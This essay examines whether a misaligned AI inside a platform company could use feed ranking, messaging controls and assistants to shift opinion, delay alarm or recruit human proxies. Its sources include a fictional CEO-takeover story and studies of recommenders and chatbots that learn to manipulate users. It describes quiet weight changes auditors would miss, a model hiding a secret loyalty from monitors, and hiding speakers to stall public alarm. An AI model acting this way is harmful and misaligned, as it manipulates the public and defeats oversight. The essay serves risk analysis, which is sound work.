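# Could an AI inside one platform company use feeds and messaging services to sway the public?

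## How feeds and messaging services decide what people see

A platform company runs a consumer feed, a messaging service or both. A handful of these companies shape much of what billions of people read, watch and send to each other. The question is whether a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) that controlled these systems at a single company could shift public opinion, delay public alarm or get people to act for it.

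A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a service selects and orders for each user. Early social media feeds were chronological, showing posts from followed accounts with the newest first, which left the operator little to decide. Today the large services default to a feed built by a ranking system, which is software that picks candidate posts, scores them and sorts them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of US adults name social media as their main news source, and half get news there at least sometimes.

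### How a ranking system builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has the best-documented ranking system because it published much of the code in January 2026. PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing trade publication, examined the release in detail.

When a user opens the app, X gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by accounts the user follows and from the rest of the service. The rest of the service has far too many posts to score one by one, so one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns each post into a similar list, and the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's become candidates. Ten filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted keywords.

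Next, a model adapted from Grok-1, a language model built by X's sister company xAI, predicts how the user will respond to each candidate post. It uses what the user has liked, replied to and shared before to estimate the probability of 15 separate actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click and a follow. Four of the 15 are negative: marking the post "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post.

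The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + … and so on through all 15 actions.

The four bad signs have negative weights, so they lower a post's score. The system then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly and adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. It sorts the posts by score, takes the top ones and runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis of a later version of the code, found that the system selects 50 posts to show 35, so that enough remain after the final check.

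The weights matter more than they appear to. In a simplified example, two posts compete for the same slot, and only likes and replies count. A like has a weight of 1.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 10 | Score if a reply weighs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.255 |

With a reply weight of 10, post A scores 0.30 and post B scores 0.26, so post A ranks higher. With a weight of 5, post A scores 0.20 and post B scores 0.255, so post B ranks higher. The order flips at a weight of about 7.9. Changing this one number changes what users see without removing any post, so post A's author has no deletion to complain about, and an auditor who counted takedowns would not detect the change.

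X left the real weights out of its January release. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the later code gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, the same ratio as in the first version of the example. The company has used very different weights in the past. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, describes a file from an earlier system that Twitter published in 2023. In that file, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answers was worth 75. A reply was therefore worth 54 likes, and post A would have beaten post B by about 1.18 to 0.30. The comparison across years is rough, since the model that supplies the probabilities has also changed, but it suggests that an operator can change a weight greatly in the ordinary course of business.

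A higher reply weight favours posts that provoke replies, on every subject and for every user. To tilt a feed on one subject, an operator needs to know which posts are about that subject, and at least one company now has this information. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li told investors that a large language model processes every public post in Instagram's main feed and in Reels, its short-video section. The model analyses each post on dimensions "from topics to tone", and the results can go to the systems for ranking, recommendation and policy enforcement. An operator with such labels could multiply the score of every post on one topic by 0.8. In the example, with the reply weight back at 10, if post A were on that topic and post B were not, post A would fall from 0.30 to 0.24 and rank below post B, which would stay at 0.26. Meta did not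 describe using its labels this way.

Meta's feeds broadly resemble X's. On the July call, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg described the same two pools of material: posts from friends and followed accounts, and posts from creators the user does not follow. He expects AI-generated content to become a third. Li added that AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps with little human direction) already help to test ranking changes.

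Users have some control over their feeds. They choose whom to follow, block and mute, and Instagram now has a page where they can describe in ordinary language what they want to see. Ranking also depends on engagement, meaning measured actions such as likes, replies, shares and watch time. If an operator pushed posts that people disliked, engagement would probably fall, and everyone else in the company who tracks it would see the drop. This limits crude manipulation more than it limits slightly favoring some posts over others that users would have enjoyed about equally.

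Published code gives outsiders only a limited view of how a feed chooses posts. As of May 2026, X's documentation still described two sources of posts and a weighted combination of predicted actions used to sort them. In January, however, X withheld the trained model, its training data and the weights, and its documentation acknowledged some differences from the system in use. Without those parts, as PPC Land pointed out, researchers cannot run the system or reproduce its results. They also cannot check why a particular user saw a particular post.

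### What encryption leaves to the operator

Private messages go to recipients the sender chooses, so the platform does not rank them as it ranks posts in a feed. On many services, the operator also cannot read them. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's phone scrambles each message, and only the devices in the conversation hold the keys to unscramble it. WhatsApp encrypts personal chats this way by default, so an AI that controlled every WhatsApp server could not read or rewrite a private message in transit. Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat, does not use end-to-end encryption, so its owner, Tencent, can read messages and block them based on their content.

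Encryption protects little besides the text of the message. The operator still writes the app, which has to show the message in readable form on the sender's and recipient's phones. A malicious update could defeat the encryption completely by copying or altering the text before the phone encrypts it. But the altered code would have to be on users' phones, where outside security researchers can examine it, which makes it riskier than changing a ranking weight on a company server they can't access.

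The operator can also influence messaging without tampering with the encryption. Its servers must be able to identify the sending and receiving accounts, so they can delay or drop messages without reading them. The app controls which notifications light up a phone and which arrive silently, and it suggests contacts and groups, which affects who talks to whom. The operator can also read public channels, in which one account posts to any number of followers, and can recommend them or leave them out of search results.

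Forwarding limits are a less obvious way for messaging services to affect what people see. WhatsApp lets a user forward a message to at most five chats at a time, or only one if the message has already been forwarded many times. The app can enforce this without the company knowing what the message is about. If one person in each chat forwards a message to five new chats, the fourth round reaches 625 new chats. With a limit of two, it reaches 16. Real messages spread far less neatly. The limit applies to false rumours and true warnings alike, and the operator can change it at any time.

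The operator of a service can also send a broadcast message, which is a message or notification that goes to all or many of its users. No outside account can match its reach. It is also the most conspicuous tool on the list, since millions of people would receive the same words and could compare them. A ranking change is harder to notice because each user sees a slightly different feed and has nothing to compare it with.

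A built-in assistant is harder to classify because it talks to people one at a time, as a friend would, yet one company runs every copy. Encryption does not limit what the assistant tells people, because it is itself a party to the conversation. Zuckerberg said in July that WhatsApp was already the leading place where people use Meta AI. Meta had just added an incognito mode for assistant conversations that "even Meta can't see". Ordinary conversations presumably lack that guarantee. More than a million businesses a week were also using Meta's agents to talk to customers or complete sales.

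Since then Meta has launched Muse, a personal agent that shops for its users and connects to their email and calendars. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set it up, and that about a quarter of them use it on a given day. That is about 2.5 million daily users, far fewer than Meta's feeds have. But unlike a feed, which only shows people content, an agent with access to their email and shopping can act on their behalf.

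### Who runs the largest services

Meta and Tencent stand out in the 2026 figures because each owns both a very large feed and a very large messaging service. Tencent's Weixin combines messaging with a video feed called Channels. Tencent's third-quarter results announcement, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), gives account numbers and reports that total time spent on Channels grew by more than 20% in a year. The most recent separate figure for WhatsApp comes from a trade press article, *Meta still has widest social media reach* (Hutchinson, 2026), which put Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp at more than 3 billion users each.

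| Service | Owner | Kind | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger together | Meta | Both | 3.64 billion a day | Meta, October 2026 |
| Facebook | Meta | Feed | More than 2 billion a day | Meta, July 2026 |
| Instagram | Meta | Feed | 2 billion a day | Meta, July 2026 |
| Threads | Meta | Feed | More than 500 million a month | Meta, July 2026 |
| WhatsApp | Meta | Messaging | More than 3 billion | Hutchinson, July 2026 |
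| Weixin and WeChat | Tencent | Both | 1.449 billion accounts a month | Tencent, November 2026 |
| QQ | Tencent | Messaging | 533 million mobile accounts a month | Tencent, November 2026 |

Daily and monthly figures are not directly comparable, and Tencent counts accounts while Meta counts people. Meta's 3.64 billion, more than two in five people alive, is an average for July to September, up 3% on the year before according to WGAU's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026), an Associated Press report. X is much smaller, and Zuckerberg said in October that Meta's rival service, Threads, had overtaken it in monthly users. The most detailed public knowledge of how ranking works comes from X, so applying it to the largest feeds calls for some caution.

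### How researchers measure an effect

These figures measure how many people an operator can reach, not how many it can persuade. Researchers mostly study persuasion with randomised experiments, in which they assign people to treatments at random. The groups then start out alike on average, so a later difference between them, beyond what luck would produce, comes from the treatment.

Companies run their own randomised experiments, called A/B tests, to compare two versions of a service on live users. With millions of people in each group, a company can detect changes that a university study of a few thousand would miss. Li told investors in July that Meta's largest improvement to Reels ranking from a single release to date had raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

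Participants in experiments do not always follow their assigned treatment. An intention-to-treat effect is the average difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied, so it tends to understate the treatment's effect on those who actually receive it. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, for example, about 85% of participants reported that they had mostly or always kept to their assigned feed, and the intention-to-treat figures include the rest.

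Two units come up often. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages. If support rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or by 10% of its starting level. A standard deviation (s.d.) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and researchers use it to compare effects on questions with different scales. If answers follow a bell curve and 100 people are lined up from lowest to highest, a rise of 0.1 s.d. moves a person from the middle to about where the 54th person was before.

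## The argument that an AI inside one platform company could steer a society

The argument has five premises, and the conclusion needs all of them:

1. A misaligned AI gains control of the ranking system or the messaging service at one platform company.
2. It has aims of its own, and a change in what people believe or do would serve them.
3. Ranking and messages can change beliefs or behaviour enough to matter for those aims.
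4. The change comes before people notice and respond.
5. Rival companies and governments do not undo it.

An argument with five plausible premises can still have an unlikely conclusion. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%. At 90% each, it would be about 59%. The premises are also in tension, because a harder push on a feed probably changes more minds, but people are more likely to notice it.

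AI agents already have some access to ranking at Meta, where they help test ranking changes. This is far from control, though, and most of the dispute is about what an AI could do once it had control.

Whether an AI inside one platform company could steer a society depends on its aim. It might aim to shift opinion about a candidate or a law across a large part of the population. It might aim to delay alarm, so that people learn of a danger, or learn that others are worried too, only when it is too late to act. Or it might aim to direct human proxies, who act for an AI or a hidden operator, knowingly or not. All three aims require an AI with goals of its own, but they differ in the other premises they require.

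| Premise | Shifting opinion | Delaying alarm | Directing human proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The ranking of a large feed | Ranking, search, notifications or forwarding limits | A private channel, such as messages or a built-in assistant |
| Size of effect | A small average change across millions of people | No change of mind, only later or scarcer information | A large change in what a few people do |
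| Time before people respond | Long enough to reach a vote or a decision | Until nobody can stop the danger | Until the proxies have acted |
| Rivals and governments | Other feeds and the press do not cancel the change | No other service carries the warning | Nobody stops the proxies or reverses what they did |

Delaying alarm looks easiest in the row on size, because it doesn't require persuading anyone. It looks hardest in the row on rivals, because one credible warning on another service may be enough to raise the alarm. A campaign to shift opinion can partly succeed on one service even if the others operate normally.

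### A scenario in which an AI boosts one executive

Alex Kastner's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025) is a story in which an AI biases social media in one man's favor. Kastner wrote it with the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and set it at a fictional AI company called OpenBrain.

In August 2027, OpenBrain's chief executive, who fears the government will push him aside, orders an unmonitored AI model to train a secret loyalty to him into the company's other models. A few employees grant the necessary access because he tells them it is for an investigation into insider threats. Each model then passes the loyalty to its successor. Early in 2028, the newest model, Agent-5, helps persuade the US government to merge the country's leading AI projects into one, which sidelines OpenBrain's rivals.

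Social media enters the story only after that. By late 2028, Agent-5 runs the ranking algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes the code the companies use. It quietly boosts favorable stories about the chief executive and pushes down unfavorable ones. It also writes his speeches, tells him what to post and sabotages his rivals at important moments. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually becomes the real ruler behind a powerless president.

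Kastner states four assumptions: developers learn in time how to give AIs the goals they intend; checking which goals an AI has remains harder, so nobody catches the plot; one company and one country have a commanding lead; and the chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner admits some tension between the first two, since developers who cannot tell what goals an AI has will struggle to make sure it has the right ones.

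The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, assuming no AI takes over first, range from 2% to 20%. Those guesses cover every route to dictatorship, so they don't show how much the feeds contribute. In the story, the same AI also advises politicians, runs robot factories and plants hidden flaws in autonomous weapons, so the chief executive might have won even without the feeds.

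The story also leaves out the hardest part of steering a society from inside one platform company, which is that users could still compare their feeds with those of other companies. Kastner's AI works inside most social media companies at once, so few users have an untouched feed for comparison. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog asked for a version with two or three rival AI companies of roughly equal capability, which would make the premise about rivals harder to defend.

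Agent-5 does what the chief executive wants, so it is not misaligned from his point of view. In the story, he supplies administrator rights and gets staff to open doors. Without his help, a misaligned AI would have to obtain both by deceiving someone or breaking in. There might also be no person who visibly benefits from its actions. Investigators who found that a feed favoured one man would know whom to question, but a feed that played down news of AI accidents could pass for an ordinary commercial decision. An AI also cannot hold office, so it would need a human proxy for any part of the plan that required holding office.

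Kastner points out that an outside observer could hardly distinguish a chief executive who seizes power with a loyal AI from an AI that exploits the chief executive and later turns on him. One commenter added that a secretly loyal model must already be able to hide its loyalty from monitors and pass it on to its successor, and that doing the same with another goal would not be much harder. An auditor might therefore establish that a feed had been deliberately biased without learning whether a person or an AI was responsible.

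### How far a quiet tilt could move politics

Another commenter doubted that the quiet parts of the plan would achieve much, guessing that slightly biased media and slight sabotage could not multiply the odds of the chief executive becoming dictator by more than ten (a "Bayes factor of 10").

The effect of multiplying the odds by ten depends on the starting chance. It raises a chance of 1 in 1,000 to about 1%, a chance of 1% to about 9%, and a chance of 10% to 53%. The same push therefore helps someone already close to power much more than an outsider. The sceptic thought the chief executive's starting chance was too low for a factor of ten to make success likely, and called the whole estimate a low-confidence guess.

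The sceptic compared the AI in the story to TikTok, the Chinese-founded video app, which a few years earlier could have tilted its feed about as well. The sceptic did not believe TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power, even one who started from as strong a position as the chief executive, because the losing side would have noticed that something was wrong. An AI could try to discredit the people who complained, but it would then be running a large cover-up rather than a plan too subtle for anyone to work out.

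Kastner replied that an AI could tailor each nudge to a particular person's emotional triggers. It might need only the political skill of the best humans, if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence over all of them. Kastner added that multiplying the odds by ten matters most for someone who starts with power and prestige, as the chief executive does.

Another commenter compared Agent-5 to a million humanoid robots, each no better than an expert fighter, that together could defeat the US army. The comparison fits conversation better than feed ranking, because a million copies of an AI can hold a million conversations at once but must share the same limited slots in people's feeds.

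One commenter also objected that the argument lacked a mechanism. The commenter knew of plenty of research on nudging large categories of people, but no evidence that an AI could get a chosen individual to do a specific thing. If this is right, evidence that an AI can shift opinion does not by itself show that it can direct human proxies.

The sceptic first assumed that Agent-5 was only somewhat better than humans at politics. The forecast behind the story rates it "wildly superhuman", and the sceptic conceded that at that level the manipulation's chance of success was above 50%. The remaining disagreement is about an AI roughly as good at politics as the best people, and neither side offered a measurement.

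### Why conversation may matter more than the feed

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) expected feeds to be less persuasive than conversation. Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from fellow AI safety researcher Carl Shulman, thought people probably overrated the effects of social media persuasion. She found no clear example of an easy way to influence people at scale. The evidence on whether social media made people more left-wing or right-wing was mixed. Canvassing and other campaign methods in the US seemed to have small effects, if any, and only about 5% of Americans switched their party leaning in either direction between 2011 and 2017.

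She did find some measurable effects of propaganda and misinformation, typically one or two percentage points of the vote. Many came from very light exposure, such as a few minutes of television a week. Whether an effect of that size counts as small depends on the aim. It could decide a close election, but it would not be enough to turn a population in favour of something it hates.

Barnes also made an evolutionary argument. Our ancestors probably did better if they were good at manipulating others and hard to manipulate themselves, so natural selection should have made people resistant to most of the easy tricks. She concluded that a short interaction with an untrusted party should rarely change someone's actions in an important way.

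This argument seems stronger against a chatbot with an agenda than against a ranking system. People can be on guard against a stranger trying to sell them something. In a feed, the posts may come from friends and be sincere, and the operator only chooses which ones to show. Our ancestors dealt with gossips who left things out, but not with anyone who silently chose among thousands of messages for each listener.

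Barnes argued that AI could persuade people through hours of personal interaction. Friends and partners probably influence people's views far more than advertisements do, but a campaign cannot give every voter a charming friend. AI could remove that limit if people spend a lot of time with AI companions, tutors, therapists and assistants. She described three levels of persuasive ability and estimated the chance that each would become feasible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI could make long-range strategic plans.

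| Ability | What it would mean | Her estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuasion | Someone knows that the AI may be lying, talks to it for as long as they like, and has about an even chance of trusting it above other sources for the next few days | 15% |
| Companion | After some months there is an even chance of an emotional bond, with as much effect on opinions as a charismatic, opinionated partner | 30% |
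| Assistant | The AI is so reliable on everyday matters that there is an even chance of the user also turning to it on questions they cannot check, and letting it filter their news | 30% |

She called these "very made-up numbers", but her reasons were more concrete. She argued that persuasion is easy to train because a developer can ask people what they think after each conversation and reward the AI for changing their answers. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats. But what people say straight after a chat may not be what they believe a month later, and it is a poor guide to what they will do.

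In one of her pessimistic sketches, companies threatened with regulation use their companion bots to win public sympathy, and users rally to an AI friend that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". The companies direct the bots in this sketch, but a misaligned AI that controlled the bots could make the same appeal for itself.

Barnes estimated that persuasion, as a problem separate from misaligned AI, is perhaps a tenth as dangerous as standard alignment failures. She also suggested that about a quarter of existential risk scenarios resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion. The second estimate is the one that covers a misaligned AI inside a platform company. But she regarded manipulation as just one tool for an AI capable of superhuman strategy, and thought hacking or something else might be more useful to it.

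A reader replied that Barnes had paid too much attention to exotic chatbots and too little to feeds and propaganda. In the reader's more "mundane" scenario, AI cuts the cost of censorship a hundredfold and doubles the effect of propaganda. The reader supposed, for illustration, that each weekly hour of slanted content had moved a person 2 percentile points along the ideological spectrum in 2020. Someone who watched three hours a week would have moved 6 points then and would move 12 with the new tools. The 2-point figure is a guess, so the 12-point result is uncertain too, but the scenario requires no new kind of product.

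### Slow decline, or a few well-chosen people

A society might also lose some of its ability to respond even if nobody plans it. In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) expected persuasion tools to improve slowly while defences improved too. The result would be a decline in "collective epistemology", a society's ability to work out what is true, but "not a massive one". Kokotajlo labelled the post speculation and did not rule out something worse.

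He still thought that a modest decline mattered, because a society that reasons worse is slower to notice and fix problems, including unsafe AI. In his view, the key date is the last day on which people could still prevent a takeover, which may come well before the takeover itself. This is most relevant to delaying alarm, because a misaligned AI might not have to confuse anybody if the public was already slow to agree on what was happening. But a general decline would not be evidence that an AI could steer opinion in a direction of its choice, and public confusion could hinder an AI's campaign as well as everyone else's.

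*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a later essay, leaves the public almost entirely out of its argument. It grew out of a debate with a friend who believed that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". The friend argued that people adapt to new tricks and push back, so a society does not fall to a single exploit as a computer can. The essay answers that Lenin and Bonaparte took over countries with human abilities, and that a more capable AI could help human proxies do the same. The AI could back several proxies and put more effort into those who made progress.

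The first targets would be the heads of AI companies. The essay says that their careers select for optimism about AI and that they are biased in favour of what they helped to create, so an AI might persuade them without extraordinary skill. An AI could gain a great deal by influencing such a company, because the company's models write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to close to a billion people. Similarly, an AI inside a platform company might first gain control of the feed by persuading one senior person there.

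Using many proxies has a drawback that the essay doesn't mention. Suppose that each proxy independently has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 5% chance of exposing the AI. With 100 proxies, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, but the chance that none exposes the AI is only 0.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why using many proxies suits an AI that can survive exposure much better than one that depends on secrecy.

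The essay's present-day evidence is "AI psychosis", a loose name for cases in which people become deluded through long conversations with a chatbot, sometimes with serious consequences for them. These cases suggest that AI can deeply affect some people, but they do not show that it can do this to a person it has picked in advance. The essay also acknowledges that those affected are probably more mentally ill than average.

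Commenters raised further doubts. One applied the evolutionary argument to the persuader, suggesting that AI may overtake people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion, because human minds have had a very long time to become good at persuasion and almost none to become good at mathematics. But the commenter was unsure, since language models already write good legal arguments. Another imagined a likeable AI bringing together a handful of talented people who trust each other because they all trust it, but had noticed that young technical professionals, the most useful recruits, seemed unusually resistant to becoming attached to a chatbot.

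Someone also asked what an AI could do with its new influence if it still needed humans to run the economy. The reply was that the AI would convince everyone that alignment was solved, speed up robot deployment, and take over once the robots could do the work. In that plan, the AI would both direct a few proxies and delay general alarm.

### What would count as evidence

Kastner doesn't propose a test, but experiments would support the story if changes too small for users to notice shifted their opinion of a particular person and kept shifting it for months. Effects that appear only when the slant is obvious, or that fade within days, would count against it.

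If a platform's owner had lifted a weak candidate into power without the losing side realising, the sceptic in the comments would have to take that case seriously. But such a case would be hard to find even if it had happened, because people can't report bias they don't notice. Experiments and internal company records are therefore better evidence than a lack of scandals.

Barnes wanted data on how often the best politicians win people over in person, and how far people's beliefs move when they find a partner or a social circle with different views. She also wanted to know whether an opinion from an AI persona carries the same social weight as one from a friend. If long conversations with AI changed people no more than a leaflet does, her case for companions and assistants would be much weaker. The reader who preferred the mundane scenario asked for measurements of the cost of censorship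 and the effect of propaganda throughout history, compared with the influence of face-to-face conversation, random drift and contact with reality.

A single experiment would settle little about Kokotajlo's expectation, because it concerns a balance between persuasion and defence that shifts over years. Testing it would require repeated measurements of both, including how quickly people recognise and correct false claims.

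Average effects are nearly useless for testing the argument in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*. If a message wins over 50 people out of a million, the average effect is 0.005 percentage points, which most experiments could never detect. The relevant evidence is whether individuals in positions of trust have taken a specific action that required sacrifice because an AI or a hidden operator steered them into it, and how often the people approached refused or reported the attempt.

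## Formal models of ranking, belief change and collective alarm

Kastner's story and the replies to it rely on guesses about how far a feed can sway people. In a mathematical model, such guesses become explicit assumptions, so a reader can see which one the conclusion depends on. Some of these models explain why a ranking system might change what its users want, which is relevant to shifting public opinion. Others explain how hiding what some people say can keep others quiet, which could delay alarm.

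### How a ranking system could gain by changing its users

Researchers call a ranking system like X's myopic because it scores each post by the user's predicted response and does not account for how the post changes the user over time. A company can instead train a ranking system by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for them and adjusts itself to increase its total reward over time. On a feed, the reward is usually engagement.

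Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, express the goal of such a system as a sum. In simplified form:

total = R(state 1, post 1) + R(state 2, post 2) + … + R(state H, post H)

The state is everything in the user's mind that affects how they respond, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. R is the engagement that a post gets from a user in that state, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps the system plans for. Post 1 earns the engagement in the first term, but it also helps determine state 2, which affects every later term. This gives the system an incentive to change the user. A post that gets little engagement today can still be the best choice if it makes the user engage more with later posts. A myopic system counts only the first term, so it gains nothing by changing the user.

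Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100 but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each one after that scores +100, so three in a row total +100. For any horizon longer than two steps, showing Bob conspiracy theories every time gives the highest total score, although he would have objected at the start.

Scoring every post by Bob's original preferences protects him if he starts out sceptical, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will feed him conspiracy theories indefinitely. The researchers compared eight possible objectives. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or was so cautious that in many settings the system would do nothing. Shortening the system's planning horizon reduces the incentive for some kinds of influence but can create incentives for others.

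An engagement reward favours whatever state of mind produces the most engagement, which might be a passion for football. A misaligned AI that could edit the reward, as an AI agent at YouTube already does, could add a term for a belief it wanted to spread. Platforms don't record beliefs directly, so the AI would need some way to measure them, but it might be able to use the topic and tone of a user's own posts. The formula also assumes that posts can change the user's state enough to matter.

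### What the simulations assumed

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) considered a recommender that its owner judges by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by making better predictions or by making users more predictable. They called such a change in users "auto-induced distributional shift", meaning a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They and other researchers built small simulated worlds to see whether learning software would find the second strategy.

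Myopic training normally keeps software from acting on this incentive, and Krueger and colleagues tested how easily the incentive comes back. In one test, a move lost half a point immediately and gained a full point at the next step. A myopic learner, which counts only the immediate reward, should avoid the move, and the basic learners almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often made the move, even though each learner was still built to be myopic, because the selection favored learners that had taken the early loss and received the later gain.

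In their simulated news service, the same method improved predictions and made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. The researchers had built drift into the simulation by assuming that seeing an article always raised a user's interest in similar ones, and that users who liked what they saw came back more often. The result about selection seems more likely to apply to real platforms. A company that runs A/B tests and keeps whichever version has the best long-run engagement is also selecting among copies, so it might end up with a system that changes users even if no one intended that.

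*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a political feed run by a recommender system with a long horizon. The system recommended 30 posts in a row to one of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source for each post. The "strong left" user clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. Under a rule loosely based on research into polarisation, each post from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to 75%.

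The system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what users liked. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts for another quarter and left-wing posts for the rest, and did the reverse with right-wing users. A rough calculation shows how this could increase clicks. If a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts, thirty of them bring 12 clicks on average. Replacing eight with right-wing posts loses 2.4 clicks, but if that raises the click rate on the last 15 posts to 75%, it gains 5.25.

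The system did not try to manipulate the centrist user, because its posts had no effect on that user that it could exploit. It used the same three stages on partisan users who were not part of its training. Although the system reliably learned to manipulate users, a much cruder policy did about as well. That policy recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source.

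Manipulating users increased engagement in a simulation by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle. Users behaved less erratically when their tastes lay in certain regions of the circle, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. The table gives average scores, with engagement in the middle column. The last column scores the same recommendations by users' initial tastes.

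| System | Engagement | Value by original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for moving users | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users away from where they began. The penalty prevented most of this movement but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss few companies would readily accept. The myopic system also moved users in the same direction, though less, so a short horizon does not guarantee that a feed will leave users unchanged.

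Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation would be advantageous, and warned that real settings may differ. The same caution applies to all three simulations, because in each the researchers supplied the rule by which posts change people, and the software learned to exploit it. The results are good evidence that ordinary training can find a manipulative strategy where one exists, but they do not show how strongly posts change real people.

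### How close tests on real users have come

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence of this kind occurs in practice. Several live experiments from 2025 and 2026 study related questions but don't test the incentive.

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment at Netflix in which researchers randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles of one kind, such as films, and fewer of the rest. The experiment measured how recommendations affect what people choose to watch, but not whether people shown more films would still want them once the recommendations went back to normal.

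*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) followed users for longer, during and after a platform's temporary campaign to promote a social good. Users changed their behaviour, the recommender learned from the change, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. Real users and a real recommender were influencing each other, much as in the simulations. But people had designed the campaign, and the evidence suggests that the recommender adapted to users' behaviour rather than that the campaign simply persuaded them.

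By contrast, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering offensive content changed how many people saw it but not how users behaved. Offensive posts are a special case, but the trials give a reason not to assume that changing people's feeds will change their behaviour.

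The incentive also appears in conversation. Williams and Carroll (2024) trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the chatbots learned to pick them out and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An audit of 100 randomly sampled conversations would include about two vulnerable users, and could easily include none.

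A direct test would randomly assign real users to myopic or long-horizon ranking for many months, then ask about their tastes and opinions outside the app. Outsiders would struggle to run this test. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) lists platform policies and short observation periods among the limits on live experiments. A platform company could run it with its ordinary A/B testing tools.

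### People who wait for others to speak

Hiding posts can delay alarm without persuading anyone, because people who are already worried may stay silent until others speak. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold as the number or share of other people who must act before that person will, which is the point where the benefits of joining in begin to exceed the drawbacks.

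Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One will riot unprompted, one will join after seeing one rioter, one after seeing two, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with a threshold of one rioter is replaced by somebody with a threshold of two, the first person breaks a window and nobody follows.

In general, if r(t) is the share of people acting at time t, and F(x) is the share with a threshold of x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when the share no longer changes. The two crowds hold almost identical views, yet one produces 100 rioters and the other only one. Granovetter therefore warned against inferring what individuals want from what a crowd does. By the same reasoning, a quiet public may contain many worried people who are waiting for others to act first.

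Real crowds may be less sensitive than this to small changes in their makeup. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior reduces this sensitivity, presumably because someone who joins early can fill a gap.

### Hiding speakers from a crowd of 100

A feed can create such gaps by hiding people who have spoken. Suppose that 20 people out of 100 speak up about a danger unprompted, and that the other 80 have thresholds of 1, 2 and so on up to 80 visible speakers. If everyone sees the same share of the speakers, the number in the next round is:

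20 + (share visible × current speakers), rounded down, with a maximum of 100

If the feed hides half the speakers, people see only 10 of the first 20. Ten more people then speak, which makes 30. People see 15 of those 30, so the total rises to 35, then 37, 38 and 39. It stops there because people see only 19 of the 39 speakers, and the next person won't speak until they see 20.

| What the feed hides | Speakers after four rounds | Speakers in the end |
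|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| 10% of speakers | 81 | 100 |
| 20% of speakers | 66 | 96 |
| 50% of speakers | 38 | 39 |
| 50% of speakers, but half of what people see comes through other channels | 60 | 77 |

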